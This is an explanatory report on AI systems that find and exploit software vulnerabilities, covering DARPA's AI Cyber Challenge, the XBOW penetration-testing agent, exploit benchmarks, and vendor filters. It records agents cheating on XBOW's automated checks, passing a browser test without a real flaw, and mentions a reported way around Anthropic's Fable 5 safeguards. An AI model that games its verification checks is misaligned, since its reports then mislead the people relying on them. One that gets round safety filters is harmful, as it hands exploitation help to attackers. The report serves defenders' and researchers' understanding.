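All seven systems ran fuzzers, and most also had language models look for flaws directly. The two methods help each other. A fuzzer often gets stuck when a program expects a particular format. The photo viewer, for instance, might reject any file without a proper picture header. A model can read the code that checks the format and write a small Python script that produces valid files for the fuzzer to alter. Five of the systems also gave the fuzzer the models' failed attempts at a proof, in case altering them caused a crash.

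Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with a system called Atlantis. The team added any technique that found something the others missed. Before the final, it collected sample inputs and matched them to the formats the test programs expected. During the final, models wrote more inputs and described file formats, while several kinds of fuzzer ran in parallel and shared their findings. Atlantis also used concolic execution, which calculates what input would send a program down a path the tests have not reached.

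Separately, models and static analysis in Atlantis picked out suspicious code. One agent looked for an input that would reach the suspicious line, and another tried to make the program fail there. Once Atlantis had an input that proved the flaw, up to eight patching agents of different designs tried to fix it, and Atlantis stopped when one produced a valid patch. To check a patch, Atlantis rebuilt the program, ran the same input again, ran the project's own tests and had a model judge whether the patch fixed the underlying cause.

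Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, relied more heavily on models in its system, RoboDuck. The system also used fuzzing, but it was built around a list of possible bugs found by models and a static analysis tool. It ranked these using a model's confidence in its verdict on each one. Model-driven agents then tried to write proofs and patches. After 45 minutes without a proof, RoboDuck could submit a patch anyway if its earlier patches had done well enough.

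| | Team Atlanta | Theori |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 392.8 (first) | 210.7 (third) |
| Spending on cloud computing | $73,900 | $20,300 |
| Spending on language models | $29,400 | $11,500 |
| Proofs counted, and share correct | 43, 100% | 55, 62% |
| Patches counted, and share correct | 37, 84% | 63, 32% |
| Points lost for inaccuracy | 0.4 | 16.3 |

Without its lost points, Theori would have taken second place, which went to the New York company Trail of Bits. But the table doesn't prove Theori's approach was worse, because Atlanta spent far more, even on models, and Theori's system stopped scoring partway through the final. Theori still earned the highest score for proofs in Java. Atlanta might have challenged it there if Atlantis had not silently failed on every task from one Java project, which contained 7 of the 23 planted Java flaws.

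### What the finalists found

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches after 45 minutes on average, compared with two hours in the 2024 semifinal. The 45-minute average covers only the machines' work, since no maintainer had to review a patch before it earned points.

The systems found 54 of the planted flaws, a share given as 77% in some sources and 86% in others. Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, used a total of 70 planted flaws, which gives 77% found and 61% patched. An editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competition's administrator later corrected the total to 63, which gives 86% found and 68% patched. The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although the announcement describes it as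 a share of those "identified". The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

The systems also found 18 real flaws, 6 in C and 12 in Java. They produced patches for 11, all in Java, including 3 without a proof of vulnerability. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws in the meantime, a small example of rediscovery.

Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches from the competition's records. Neither they nor DARPA explain why their counts differ. DARPA published its count at the awards, while disclosure to maintainers was still under way, so the later count is probably more complete. Most of the Java flaws in the longer list are crashes caused by running out of memory or stack space. These are worth fixing, but they are far less serious than flaws that give an attacker control of a machine. The C flaws include more worrying memory errors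 in curl and Wireshark.

### What a flaw cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 "per competition task" and contrasted this with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney more carefully calls the same figure the cost per task success. A success could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle, so one flaw could produce several.

The $152 figure probably includes duplicates as well. The finalists spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

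Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 each. DARPA did not publish this figure, and it is imperfect because the money also paid for finding the real flaws, and seven teams often paid to find the same planted one. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 for each flaw it proved. None of these figures includes the cost of the two years the teams spent building their systems.

Checking the results can take more work than producing them. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, a proof for each planted flaw and had it try to patch the flaws in three separate runs. The model use cost $120, and a person then took a week to work out which patches were actually correct.

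### Reliability decided the ranking

The biggest gaps between teams came from systems breaking down. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then stopped scoring. The likely cause was Wireshark, whose compiled test programs needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system never recovered after its central machine ran out of memory. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second in finding flaws but lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in how it submitted its work. Atlantis kept scoring throughout, and much of its lead came from tasks that other systems should have been able to do.

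Zhang and colleagues ran standard methods under laboratory conditions to see how hard the tasks were. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. Claude Code patched 33 when given the proofs. The researchers thought a system that applied these basic methods reliably could have finished in the top three. The 86% figure is therefore a poor measure of what language models added.

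The models' contribution is clearer in the 22 flaws that the finalists found and ordinary fuzzing did not. Fourteen of these were in Java, where fuzzing alone had found only 4 of 23. Reaching some of them required compressed data or text in a strict pattern, which random changes rarely produce but a model can work out from the code. Fifteen of the 22 came from tasks that pointed the system to a recent code change. Big Sleep's team had likewise given its agent a starting point in 2024, instead of a whole codebase.

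Everyone failed on some other flaws. Models made mistakes when a proof required several steps of encryption and encoding. In one Java project, a fuzzer kept finding the same way to make the program hang and never reached the flaws behind it.

Of the Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check, 38% were still wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, and others broke something that the project's tests did not cover. One patch was supposed to stop an archive from writing files outside its folder, but it also changed where harmless links in the archive pointed. The best two finalists did better, though roughly one in five or six of their patches was still wrong. Maintainers therefore have to read such patches closely, even if all the tests pass.

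The finalists used models such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind those of late 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer reasoning errors, but they would not by themselves prevent operational failures such as a full disk.

### What became of the systems

All seven teams released their systems as open-source software, and DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology in critical software. Seven months later, hardly anyone outside the original teams could use them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that every system was built for the competition's cloud setup, which no longer existed. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Four teams had published a standalone version or instructions for running their system locally, but nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's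 patcher.

Chin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Atlantis, built a common platform that runs such systems on an ordinary machine and caps what they spend on models. They moved Atlantis onto it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 open-source projects, 3 of them high-severity. FuzzingBrain V2, the successor to the fourth-placed team's system, found the 41 flaws mentioned earlier. The techniques work outside the contest, but only after much more engineering, which a volunteer with one small library is unlikely to do alone.

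### Why discovery helped defenders here

In each of these cases, the finder wanted the flaw fixed and had a way to make that happen. SQLite's developers responded within a day. The contest's organisers arranged for specialists to report the real flaws to maintainers. Google controls every step for Chrome, from searching for flaws to releasing the update, and by July 2026 it was using AI to write candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities. Even so, a fix typically took weeks to reach most users.

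Bug reports can burden maintainers when they arrive without confirmation or a patch. According to Chin and colleagues, volunteers at FFmpeg criticised Google for sending them valid bugs without patches, and called the reports "CVE slop". Google wanted the software to be safer, but its reports still left the volunteers with most of the work. The curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports, many of them unconfirmed, overwhelmed its reviewers.

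An attacker doesn't need a patch or a maintainer's time. Anyone can download the contest's systems for free, and users don't have to run the half that writes patches. The contest awarded three times as many points for patches as for proofs of vulnerability, but that incentive ended with the competition. So far, the systems have been hard to set up, which has hindered both attackers and defenders.

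The work also did not require an unusual model. Gemini 1.5 Pro was publicly available when it found the SQLite flaw in 2024, and the finalists built their systems on commercial models. A trigger based on discovery alone would therefore have fired by October 2024, more than a year before Claude Opus 4.6 scanned Firefox.

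## Why do security agents such as XBOW attack the systems they protect?

Security agents such as XBOW attack the systems they protect because a successful attack is strong evidence that a flaw is real. Big Sleep and the finalists in DARPA's contest could read a program's source code and only had to make the program fail. XBOW, sold by a company of the same name, tests running websites, often without seeing the code behind them. This is a form of penetration testing, in which someone with the owner's permission tries to break into a system to learn whether an intruder could.

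### How XBOW tests a website

Suppose the photo viewer's maintainer also runs a website where people store photos with private captions. The site checks that visitors have logged in, but not that they own the photo they request, so any user can read anyone's captions. This is a logic flaw, so a fuzzer would miss it.

The maintainer gives the agent the site's address and any other useful material, such as login details, documentation or source code. The agent then maps the site's pages, the addresses that accept requests from other programs, the information each one takes and how people log in. XBOW describes one job in which the agent found 530 addresses that accept these requests, when the customer's team expected 15 to 30. People reviewing source code can only check the code they have been told about, so mapping the site can reveal parts that they would miss.

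A coordinating program decides what to test and in what order, and directs thousands of agents across the site. One agent might test whether the photo site checks who owns a photo. It would log in as one user, request another user's photo, and use the reply to adjust its next attempt. Agents can also combine weaknesses when exploiting one makes it possible to exploit the next.

The last step is to confirm the finding. Before the test, the maintainer could create two accounts, put a long random string, which testers call a canary, in a private caption on one, and let the agent use only the other. If the agent returns the string, the site must have leaked it. Once the maintainer has fixed the flaw, XBOW repeats the attack to check that it no longer works.

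*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) explained why simply asking the model whether it has found a real flaw works badly. Suppose a medical test is 99% accurate, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also flags 9,999 who are healthy, so only about 1% of those who test positive have the disease. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so a model that is usually right about each piece of code will still produce mostly false alarms.

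An agent that can run commands can still report vulnerabilities that don't exist. One agent reported that it had read a server's password file, but a quoting mistake in its command had made it read the file on its own machine instead. XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence and checks it with code that doesn't use AI. For example, if the agent reports that a page lets outsiders run scripts in other people's browsers, a program opens the page in a browser and checks whether the script runs.

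Agents sometimes cheated on these checks. Dolan-Gavitt gave three examples in which a model satisfied the browser check without finding any flaw, once because XBOW had forgotten to check what type of web address the model supplied. Canaries are harder to cheat, since a model can't guess a long random string, but retrieving one doesn't always prove there is a flaw. Some home storage devices are designed to let users read every file, so an agent can retrieve the canary from one without exploiting a flaw.

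Logic flaws are harder to confirm because the checking program would have to account for what the owner intended. XBOW's agent still found one in Redmine, a project management program, with the help of canaries that researchers had planted by hand.

### What the HackerOne ranking measured

In June 2025, XBOW reached first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other organisations. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of 1,044 of them.

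| Outcome by late June 2025 | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 | 12% |
| Accepted, but not fixed | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 20% |
| "Informative", meaning that no fix was needed | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

XBOW also wrote that the organisations had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but by its own figures they had accepted 433 of the 886 reports they had ruled on, or 49%. Adding the duplicates, most of which probably described real flaws, raises the share to 72%. Some of the flaws in the "informative" reports may also have been real, because many of those reports went to organisations whose rules excluded that kind of flaw.

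Over the previous 90 days, XBOW counted 54 critical reports, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, which puts a third of them in the top two grades. These add up to 885, more than twice the number that organisations had accepted in total. The figures must therefore include many reports that organisations had rejected, marked as duplicates or not yet reviewed, and they don't show how many of the accepted flaws were critical.

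XBOW said that its agent "requires no human input", but people helped decide which targets were worth attacking, and XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Oege de Moor, the company's founder, said that between 0 and 10% of the agent's findings were false, depending on the type of flaw.

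HackerOne awards points for the number and complexity of flaws, so someone who reports many modest flaws can outrank someone who reports a few serious ones. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins put XBOW in the first group. He gave it a score of around 17, apparently on the platform's 50-point impact scale, and said that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in "business impact". De Moor disputed that the flaws were simple. XBOW did find a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product, which affected more than 2,000 machines.

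The ranking also compared a company that had investors and specialist staff with people working alone, and HackerOne later separated the two. It did not account for cost, although XBOW was spending more on running the agent than it earned in bounties. It also did not count the flaws the agent missed, which a website's owner would most want to know about after a test that finds nothing.

### XBOW's record in 2026

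In March 2026, Microsoft credited XBOW with finding a critical flaw in one of Microsoft's online services. Two more followed in its search engine, Bing. All three could let an outside attacker run code on Microsoft's systems. Waisman (2026) wrote in *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW* that the agent had found them without source code. These flaws are more serious than most of those in the 2025 reports, but XBOW withheld the details at Microsoft's request, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to find.

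XBOW also advertises a place on Microsoft's ranking of researchers. Microsoft's *Congratulations to the top MSRC 2026 Q1 security researchers!* (2026) does not list XBOW among the leaders overall or in any of four product groups, though several of those leaders are anonymous.

XBOW's best-documented success is an attack on Chrome. In August 2026, its researchers combined three previously unknown flaws so that just opening a web page let the attacker run code on a Windows computer. Google confirmed and fixed all three, and paid $250,000, the most it offers for a single Chrome report. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) says that a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build such a chain before language models existed.

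The six days followed months of preparation. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete chain took two months. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and drafted the exploits, while people chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which pieces to join. The final run cost about $40,000 in AI usage, excluding salaries and earlier attempts. XBOW had to replace one of the flaws it was using after learning that Google already knew about it.

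Google's reward was for an exploit chain, which Microsoft's safety framework lists as an example of dangerous help from a model. The reward shows that a software maker will pay a great deal for the kind of work that safety frameworks classify as dangerous. Microsoft's concern is that a model could help someone with little skill do this work. XBOW's researchers are experts, so their success doesn't show that it could.

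Other agents work similarly. Two bounty hunters, Joseph Thacker and a partner known as JD, built one out of Claude Code and found 126 vulnerabilities in five months, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. The agent struggled to stay logged in to the sites it was testing, and at one point its attempts to do so accounted for 80% of the text it processed. Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, launched its own agent for continuous penetration testing in July, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026).

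Companies that own the source code may still want a demonstration that a bug can be exploited. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system in which more than 100 specialised agents look for bugs in the company's code, debate them and then prove that they are exploitable. On a private test program with 21 planted flaws, the system found all 21 and raised no false alarms.

### What separates a test from a break-in

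Anyone can download open-source software and attack a copy on their own computer. XBOW did this on a large scale with web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. It planted canaries in each application, then attacked the application 100 times for each of several types of flaw. Dolan-Gavitt noted that the agents did better when they had the source code. By August 2025, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities from this work and had about 650 more issues waiting. The hardest part to automate was tracking down the maintainers.

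A live website belongs to somebody else and holds other people's data. The main computer-crime laws in the United States and Britain, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Computer Misuse Act, forbid accessing a computer without authorisation. An agent that reads a stranger's private caption on the photo site is therefore running a lawful test if the maintainer has agreed to it. Without that agreement, the same requests could make its operator guilty of a crime.

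A bug bounty gives this permission in advance to anyone who keeps to its scope, which lists the systems people may test and the methods they may use. XBOW relied partly on language models to read these rules. One organisation that did not allow "automatic scanners" removed XBOW from its scheme, though the agent was doing what other organisations had invited it to do.

Some cases are less clear, such as when a researcher and a vendor disagree about how to publish a flaw. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026) describes concern that a blog post would make researchers wary of working with Microsoft. Microsoft then said it would pursue only people who break the law or do real harm through malicious activity.

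XBOW builds some of these limits into its product. Customers set which addresses the agent may touch, when it may work and how far it may go to demonstrate damage. A separate check reviews each action before the agent takes it, and the system keeps a log. Customers can also have the agent label its traffic so that their own security staff can recognise it, since it may otherwise look like an attack. This account of the controls comes from the company itself, and a thief using the same underlying model would leave them out.

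For software that researchers can run on their own computers, such as Chrome, reporting flaws matters more than having permission to attack. XBOW could attack its own copy of the browser without entering anyone else's computer. The work was defensive because XBOW reported the flaws to Google, which fixed them, instead of using them or selling them to someone who would.

Tests of a model's ability can't measure permission, scope or reporting, which all depend on the people who use the model. XBOW started out on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A model's score depends only on whether it retrieves the text, so it would be the same whether a website's owner or a criminal later used the model.

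A hazard trigger based on exploitation instead of discovery would not affect Big Sleep or the systems in DARPA's contest, but it would still restrict the ability that penetration testers need most, unless the developer gave them separate access.

### How AI reports strained bug bounties

Proof has become more important to maintainers because AI has made false reports easy to write. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, estimated that between 30 and 70% of the security reports the project received were "AI slop", a problem that had not existed two years earlier. Many of the senders believed they had found a vulnerability.

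Stenberg tried several ways to stop bad reports before ending the bounty. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, according to the technology news site LWN. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad ones. Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter who uses AI himself, supported the decision in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

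The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused new submissions because of an influx of AI-assisted research. SecurityWeek reported that Google cut the rewards for many individual Chrome bugs in the spring, although it expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. In October, Google partly reversed the cuts and quadrupled the base rates for memory-safety flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*).

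Automatic checks like XBOW's can keep false reports away from maintainers, but not every agent has checks that good. Thacker and JD added a second bot only to disprove the first one's findings, which cut the share that were false from 80% to 60%. Safeguards on models could lead to more false reports if they let a user ask for suspected flaws but block the user from demonstrating them. A file that crashes the program would usually be enough to demonstrate a flaw in software like curl, but demonstrating the photo site's flaw means reading a caption that should have been private, which already exploits the flaw.

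Maintainers still benefit from AI when somebody checks the output. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes in curl, and the project works with companies that make AI code analysis tools. Results vary even with the strongest models. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post collecting statements about the closure, also describes a scan of curl with an Anthropic model in spring 2026. The scan produced five vulnerability reports, and the project confirmed one.

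## Can finding vulnerabilities be separated from exploiting them?

Finding vulnerabilities can be only partly separated from exploiting them. On well-protected software, AI models find far more memory flaws than they can exploit. But some flaws take hardly any extra work to exploit, and even on protected software the gap narrowed quickly during 2026. In September, Google and Anthropic each released a model meant to help defenders find vulnerabilities while giving attackers less help. Both companies still rely on filters or restricted access to keep attackers from using their models to exploit vulnerabilities.

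### The steps from a flaw to an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploitation as a ladder. The benchmark tests for 16 abilities in five tiers, each making the next possible. The earlier photo viewer example shows what the steps involve.

An attacker has to reach the faulty code, for instance by giving the file a valid picture header, and then trigger the flaw. The picture with a length byte of 200 does both, so it is a proof of vulnerability.

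An exploit also has to control the overflow, so that the 136 spilled bytes put a chosen value in a chosen place, such as where the program stores the address of the code it will run next. In more complicated programs, exploit writers build reusable operations called primitives, such as one that reads any location in memory and another that writes to it. Chrome's V8 engine has an internal sandbox, so Lee and Brumley give separate credit for primitives that work inside the sandbox and those that reach beyond it.

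Protections make it harder for an attacker to gain control. If the viewer keeps a guard value just after the caption, the overflow changes that value and the program stops before using the altered address. If the operating system randomises the memory layout, the attacker doesn't know which address to write. Getting past both often takes a second flaw that reveals part of the viewer's memory.

Even a successful attacker controls only the viewer. If the operating system confines the viewer to a sandbox, taking over the whole computer requires another flaw and an exploit for it. This is why attacks on browsers and phones usually chain several flaws.

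Exploiting a logic flaw requires little of this work. On the photo website, anyone who spots the missing ownership check can exploit it immediately. Most of the benchmarks below test memory flaws, so the gap they measure is weak evidence about logic flaws.

### Why defenders sometimes go past the crash

A crash is usually enough to get a memory flaw fixed, so DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gave no points for exploits. In its predecessor, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, systems used exploits to attack their opponents' programs and also defended their own, according to Zhang and colleagues.

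Defenders try to exploit a flaw when they need to know how serious it is. *ExploitGym* describes a V8 flaw that crashed only a debugging version of the engine. The release version showed a harmless error message, so a busy maintainer might reasonably have left the flaw for later. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 altered the input until the engine read memory it shouldn't have, and eventually ran its own code on the release version. The researchers had switched off several protections for the test, and the attack failed when they turned them back on, which also helps defenders rank the flaw.

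*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from the encryption program GnuPG. A testing tool had labelled a flaw as a faulty read, but an AI agent found a way to use it to change memory too. Ranking the flaw by its label would have underestimated its severity.

Exploits also show whether a protection works. In another of these tests, an agent exploited an overflow much like the photo viewer's. The researchers then rebuilt the program with guard values, which stopped the same attack. An organisation that can't yet install the patch could use such a result to decide whether to keep the program running. But one failed attack doesn't prove that the next will fail. On 20 tasks, an agent produced working exploits for about 12% with one attempt and 25% with three.

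Demonstrating an exploit can also persuade a maintainer, which is partly why XBOW confirms the vulnerabilities it finds by exploiting them. Anthropic says in its description of its safeguards that exploit development is part of security professionals' everyday work.

### Models find more flaws than they can exploit

CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 projects, was for a while the usual measure of a model's security skill. A model passes a task by producing an input that reproduces the flaw, usually as a crash. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports a score of 86.2% for Google's security model. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one, and neither requires an exploit, though Google calls CyberGym the standard benchmark for finding vulnerabilities.

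Epoch AI, a research group, found that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that the first benchmarks people used to compare them didn't show this because both models scored close to the maximum.

Newer tests score finding a flaw separately from exploiting it. Wijayadi and colleagues tested agents on 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects. The agents received the old and patched versions of each program as binaries, the compiled files that computers run, without source code or a description of the flaw. They got one score for an input that triggered the flaw only in the old version, and another for breaking into a running copy and retrieving a secret.

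Anthropic's own test requires the model to find vulnerabilities itself. It uses about 830 entry points into open-source programs and gives the model no hints about where a flaw might be. The results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

| Test | Model | Finds or triggers a flaw | Takes control of the program |
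|---|---|---|---|
| CyberBinGym | GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| | Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |
| Anthropic's open-source test | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 of about 830 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 of about 830 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 of about 830 |
| ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview | 37 of 41 | 18 of 41 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 27 of 41 | 1 of 41 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

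Anthropic's three models were about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 took control of four times as many programs as Opus 5. A trigger based on discovery would have treated these two models alike, while one based on exploitation could have distinguished between them. Anthropic reported that it had not trained Opus 5 specifically for security work, so the model's skill at finding flaws probably came from general progress.

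Four of the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested rarely got beyond a crash. The other four built primitives inside V8's sandbox but almost never escaped it. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it had its first primitives within about 40 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. It needed 110 to 200 turns to run its own code, so most of the turns came after the crash.

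Many crashes can't be turned into an exploit, so failing to exploit one doesn't always reflect a lack of skill. Wijayadi and colleagues therefore looked at the 22 tasks that at least one agent had exploited. Opus 5 stopped at a crash on 13 of them and Kimi K3 on 17, so for these two much of the gap was a real limit on ability. GPT-5.6 stopped at a crash on only 2, so it is unclear how many of the tasks it failed could be exploited.

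One of the 22 involved Apache Arrow, a data-handling library, in which all three agents produced the same kind of crash. Opus 5 concluded that the flaw only let it read memory and got no further. GPT-5.6 rearranged the input to make the same flaw overwrite memory, then worked out which later step of the program would use the damaged data.

The target's protections also explain part of the gap. With standard protections off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws in the first version of *ExploitGym*. When the researchers repeated those 157 with protections on, it succeeded on 45. GPT-5.5 fell from 120 to 21 in the same comparison. In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6's exploits fell from 20 to 2 after the researchers rebuilt the programs with common protections, although chance and technical failures contributed to the drop. Old or neglected software often lacks these protections, so a model that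 can find flaws in it is more likely to be able to exploit them.

Results also vary by operating system. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested whether agents could build exploit primitives for flaws in the Windows and Linux kernels. Without a proof of vulnerability to start from, the best agent solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks.

### Where the gap closes

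The gap between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities has shrunk as models have improved. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the strongest models of February could barely develop exploits, even in simulations with most protections off. By September, Mythos 5.1 had produced full exploits in 222 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench with V8's protections on, and OpenAI's Astra had built complete exploit chains against a hardened browser and operating system.

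Anthropic also tests whether models can turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, without the browser's sandbox. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. For Mythos 5.1, finding one of these crashes would have been nearly the same as having an exploit. CyberBinGym did not test Mythos 5.1 or Astra, so its figures probably understate what the best models could do by late 2026.

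In some software, there has never been much of a gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and a flaw in one can let an attacker withdraw the money directly. Cheng and colleagues gave models 12 contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026, and told them to find a flaw in each and steal the funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract within eight attempts, taking a simulated $35 million.

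In ordinary software, exploiting a flaw can even be easier than finding it. When Anthropic investigated a reported way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, it found that the technique had yielded several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration. Many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that built no primitives in ExploitBench.

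Exploitation often involves discovery too. In *ExploitGym*, agents often broke in through flaws other than the one they had been given. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 captured it in 210 but used the intended flaw in only 120. In most cases where an agent used a different flaw, it had noticed a more useful one nearby. A few times it decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched for a new one. So a defender who asks an agent to test one known flaw may get a working exploit for a flaw that nobody has reported.

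### How a patch becomes an exploit

Shipping a patch only in compiled form makes it harder for attackers to see what changed, but doesn't hide it.

Wijayadi and colleagues measured how much a compiled patch helps an attacker by running GPT-5.6 on 20 tasks with and without the patched version of the program. Having the patched version raised the share of flaws the agent could trigger from 55% to 90%, and the share it could exploit from 10% to 25%. The average cost per task fell from about $37 to $31. The agent used the patched version to locate the change, and to confirm it had found the right flaw by checking that an input crashed only the old version.

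The researchers then read the records of all 26 successful attacks in their main test. In 17, the patch pointed directly to the flaw that the agent exploited. In another seven, the patch influenced the search less directly. For example, GPT-5.6 classified a patched flaw in Ghostscript, a program for processing documents, as one that would only leak information, so it searched another part of the program and found a flaw it could exploit there.

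Written descriptions helped much less. On 50 tasks where the agents already had both versions of the program, adding a description lowered GPT-5.6's success rate from 24% to 20%, a difference small enough to be chance. Kimi K3 produced one more exploit with the descriptions. A vague public advisory may therefore be of little help to an attacker who already has the update.

The measured times are short:

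| Starting point | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Firefox patches, engine run outside the browser | Claude Mythos Preview | Just under 1 hour to the first exploit |
| Old and patched binaries | GPT-5.6 | 2.1 hours per task on average, successful or not |
| Proof of vulnerability and source code, protections off | Claude Mythos Preview | 55 minutes on average, counting only successes |

The Firefox result comes from Xiao and colleagues. In the binary test, GPT-5.6 cost $28 per task. Counting failed attempts, each of its 20 successful exploits took about $140 and 11 hours of running time. An attacker could shorten that time by working on many patches at once. These were old flaws on test machines, so the figures don't show how quickly anyone would break into a real company. But 11 hours is far shorter than the 19 days that Firefox patches typically took to reach users.

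An attacker who works from patches doesn't have to discover anything, because the maintainers have already found the flaw. A limit on discovery would do little to stop these attacks, and might make them relatively more attractive, since using other people's discoveries would still be allowed.

### Google's attempt to put fixing first

Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on September 2. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google says it had invested in fixing vulnerabilities from the start and "prioritized it over offensive capabilities like exploitation". According to its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google also pairs the model with its code-repair agent, CodeMender, so that customers can find, check and fix flaws in one process.

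The model is good at repairing flaws for its price. It fixed 47.2% of the flaws in CWE-Bench, an outside test of patching, on the first attempt, while a leading model that costs considerably more fixed 47.8%. Google's Chrome security team found that the model produced 2.6 times more correct patches for Chrome than the best commercial models. It is also good at finding flaws. A Google research team used it to find a critical flaw in under two hours, which usually takes months.

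There is much less evidence that the model is worse at exploitation. Google published no exploitation score with these results, so outsiders can't compare the two abilities. One result suggests the opposite. Wiz, Google's cloud security company, found that the model's recall on an internal penetration testing benchmark was 7.5 to 9.7% higher than that of other leading models. Penetration testing often includes exploiting what the tester finds, but Google doesn't explain what this benchmark required.

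Google doesn't appear to rely on Flash Cyber's training to prevent misuse. The model has looser safeguards than the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash, and only trusted defenders can get it, through Google's Fairwind Program. Google would have less reason to restrict the model if putting repair first had left it unable to help attackers. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview's skills at patching and exploiting came from the same general improvements, so a developer may be able to delay one skill only briefly.

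### Anthropic's line between source code and binaries

Anthropic instead used filters to separate finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. Fable 5.1, the public version, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so it has all the abilities in the results above. Fable 5 blocked vulnerability discovery, but Fable 5.1 allows it for every user who supplies source code. According to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026), Anthropic still redirects requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning binaries for vulnerabilities to its Opus models.

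The filter works in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that looks related to security. A second AI model then helps decide whether to block the flagged exchange. On most of Anthropic's services, Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests in place of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that the filter triggered throughout its tests of security ability, so a user who tried those tasks would get roughly Opus 4.8's level of ability.

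Filters can be effective against people who ask openly. In *ExploitGym*, OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of tasks, and in the rest it never got beyond exploring the target. The test did not disguise its requests. Anthropic considers its own filter extremely difficult to get around, though not impossible.

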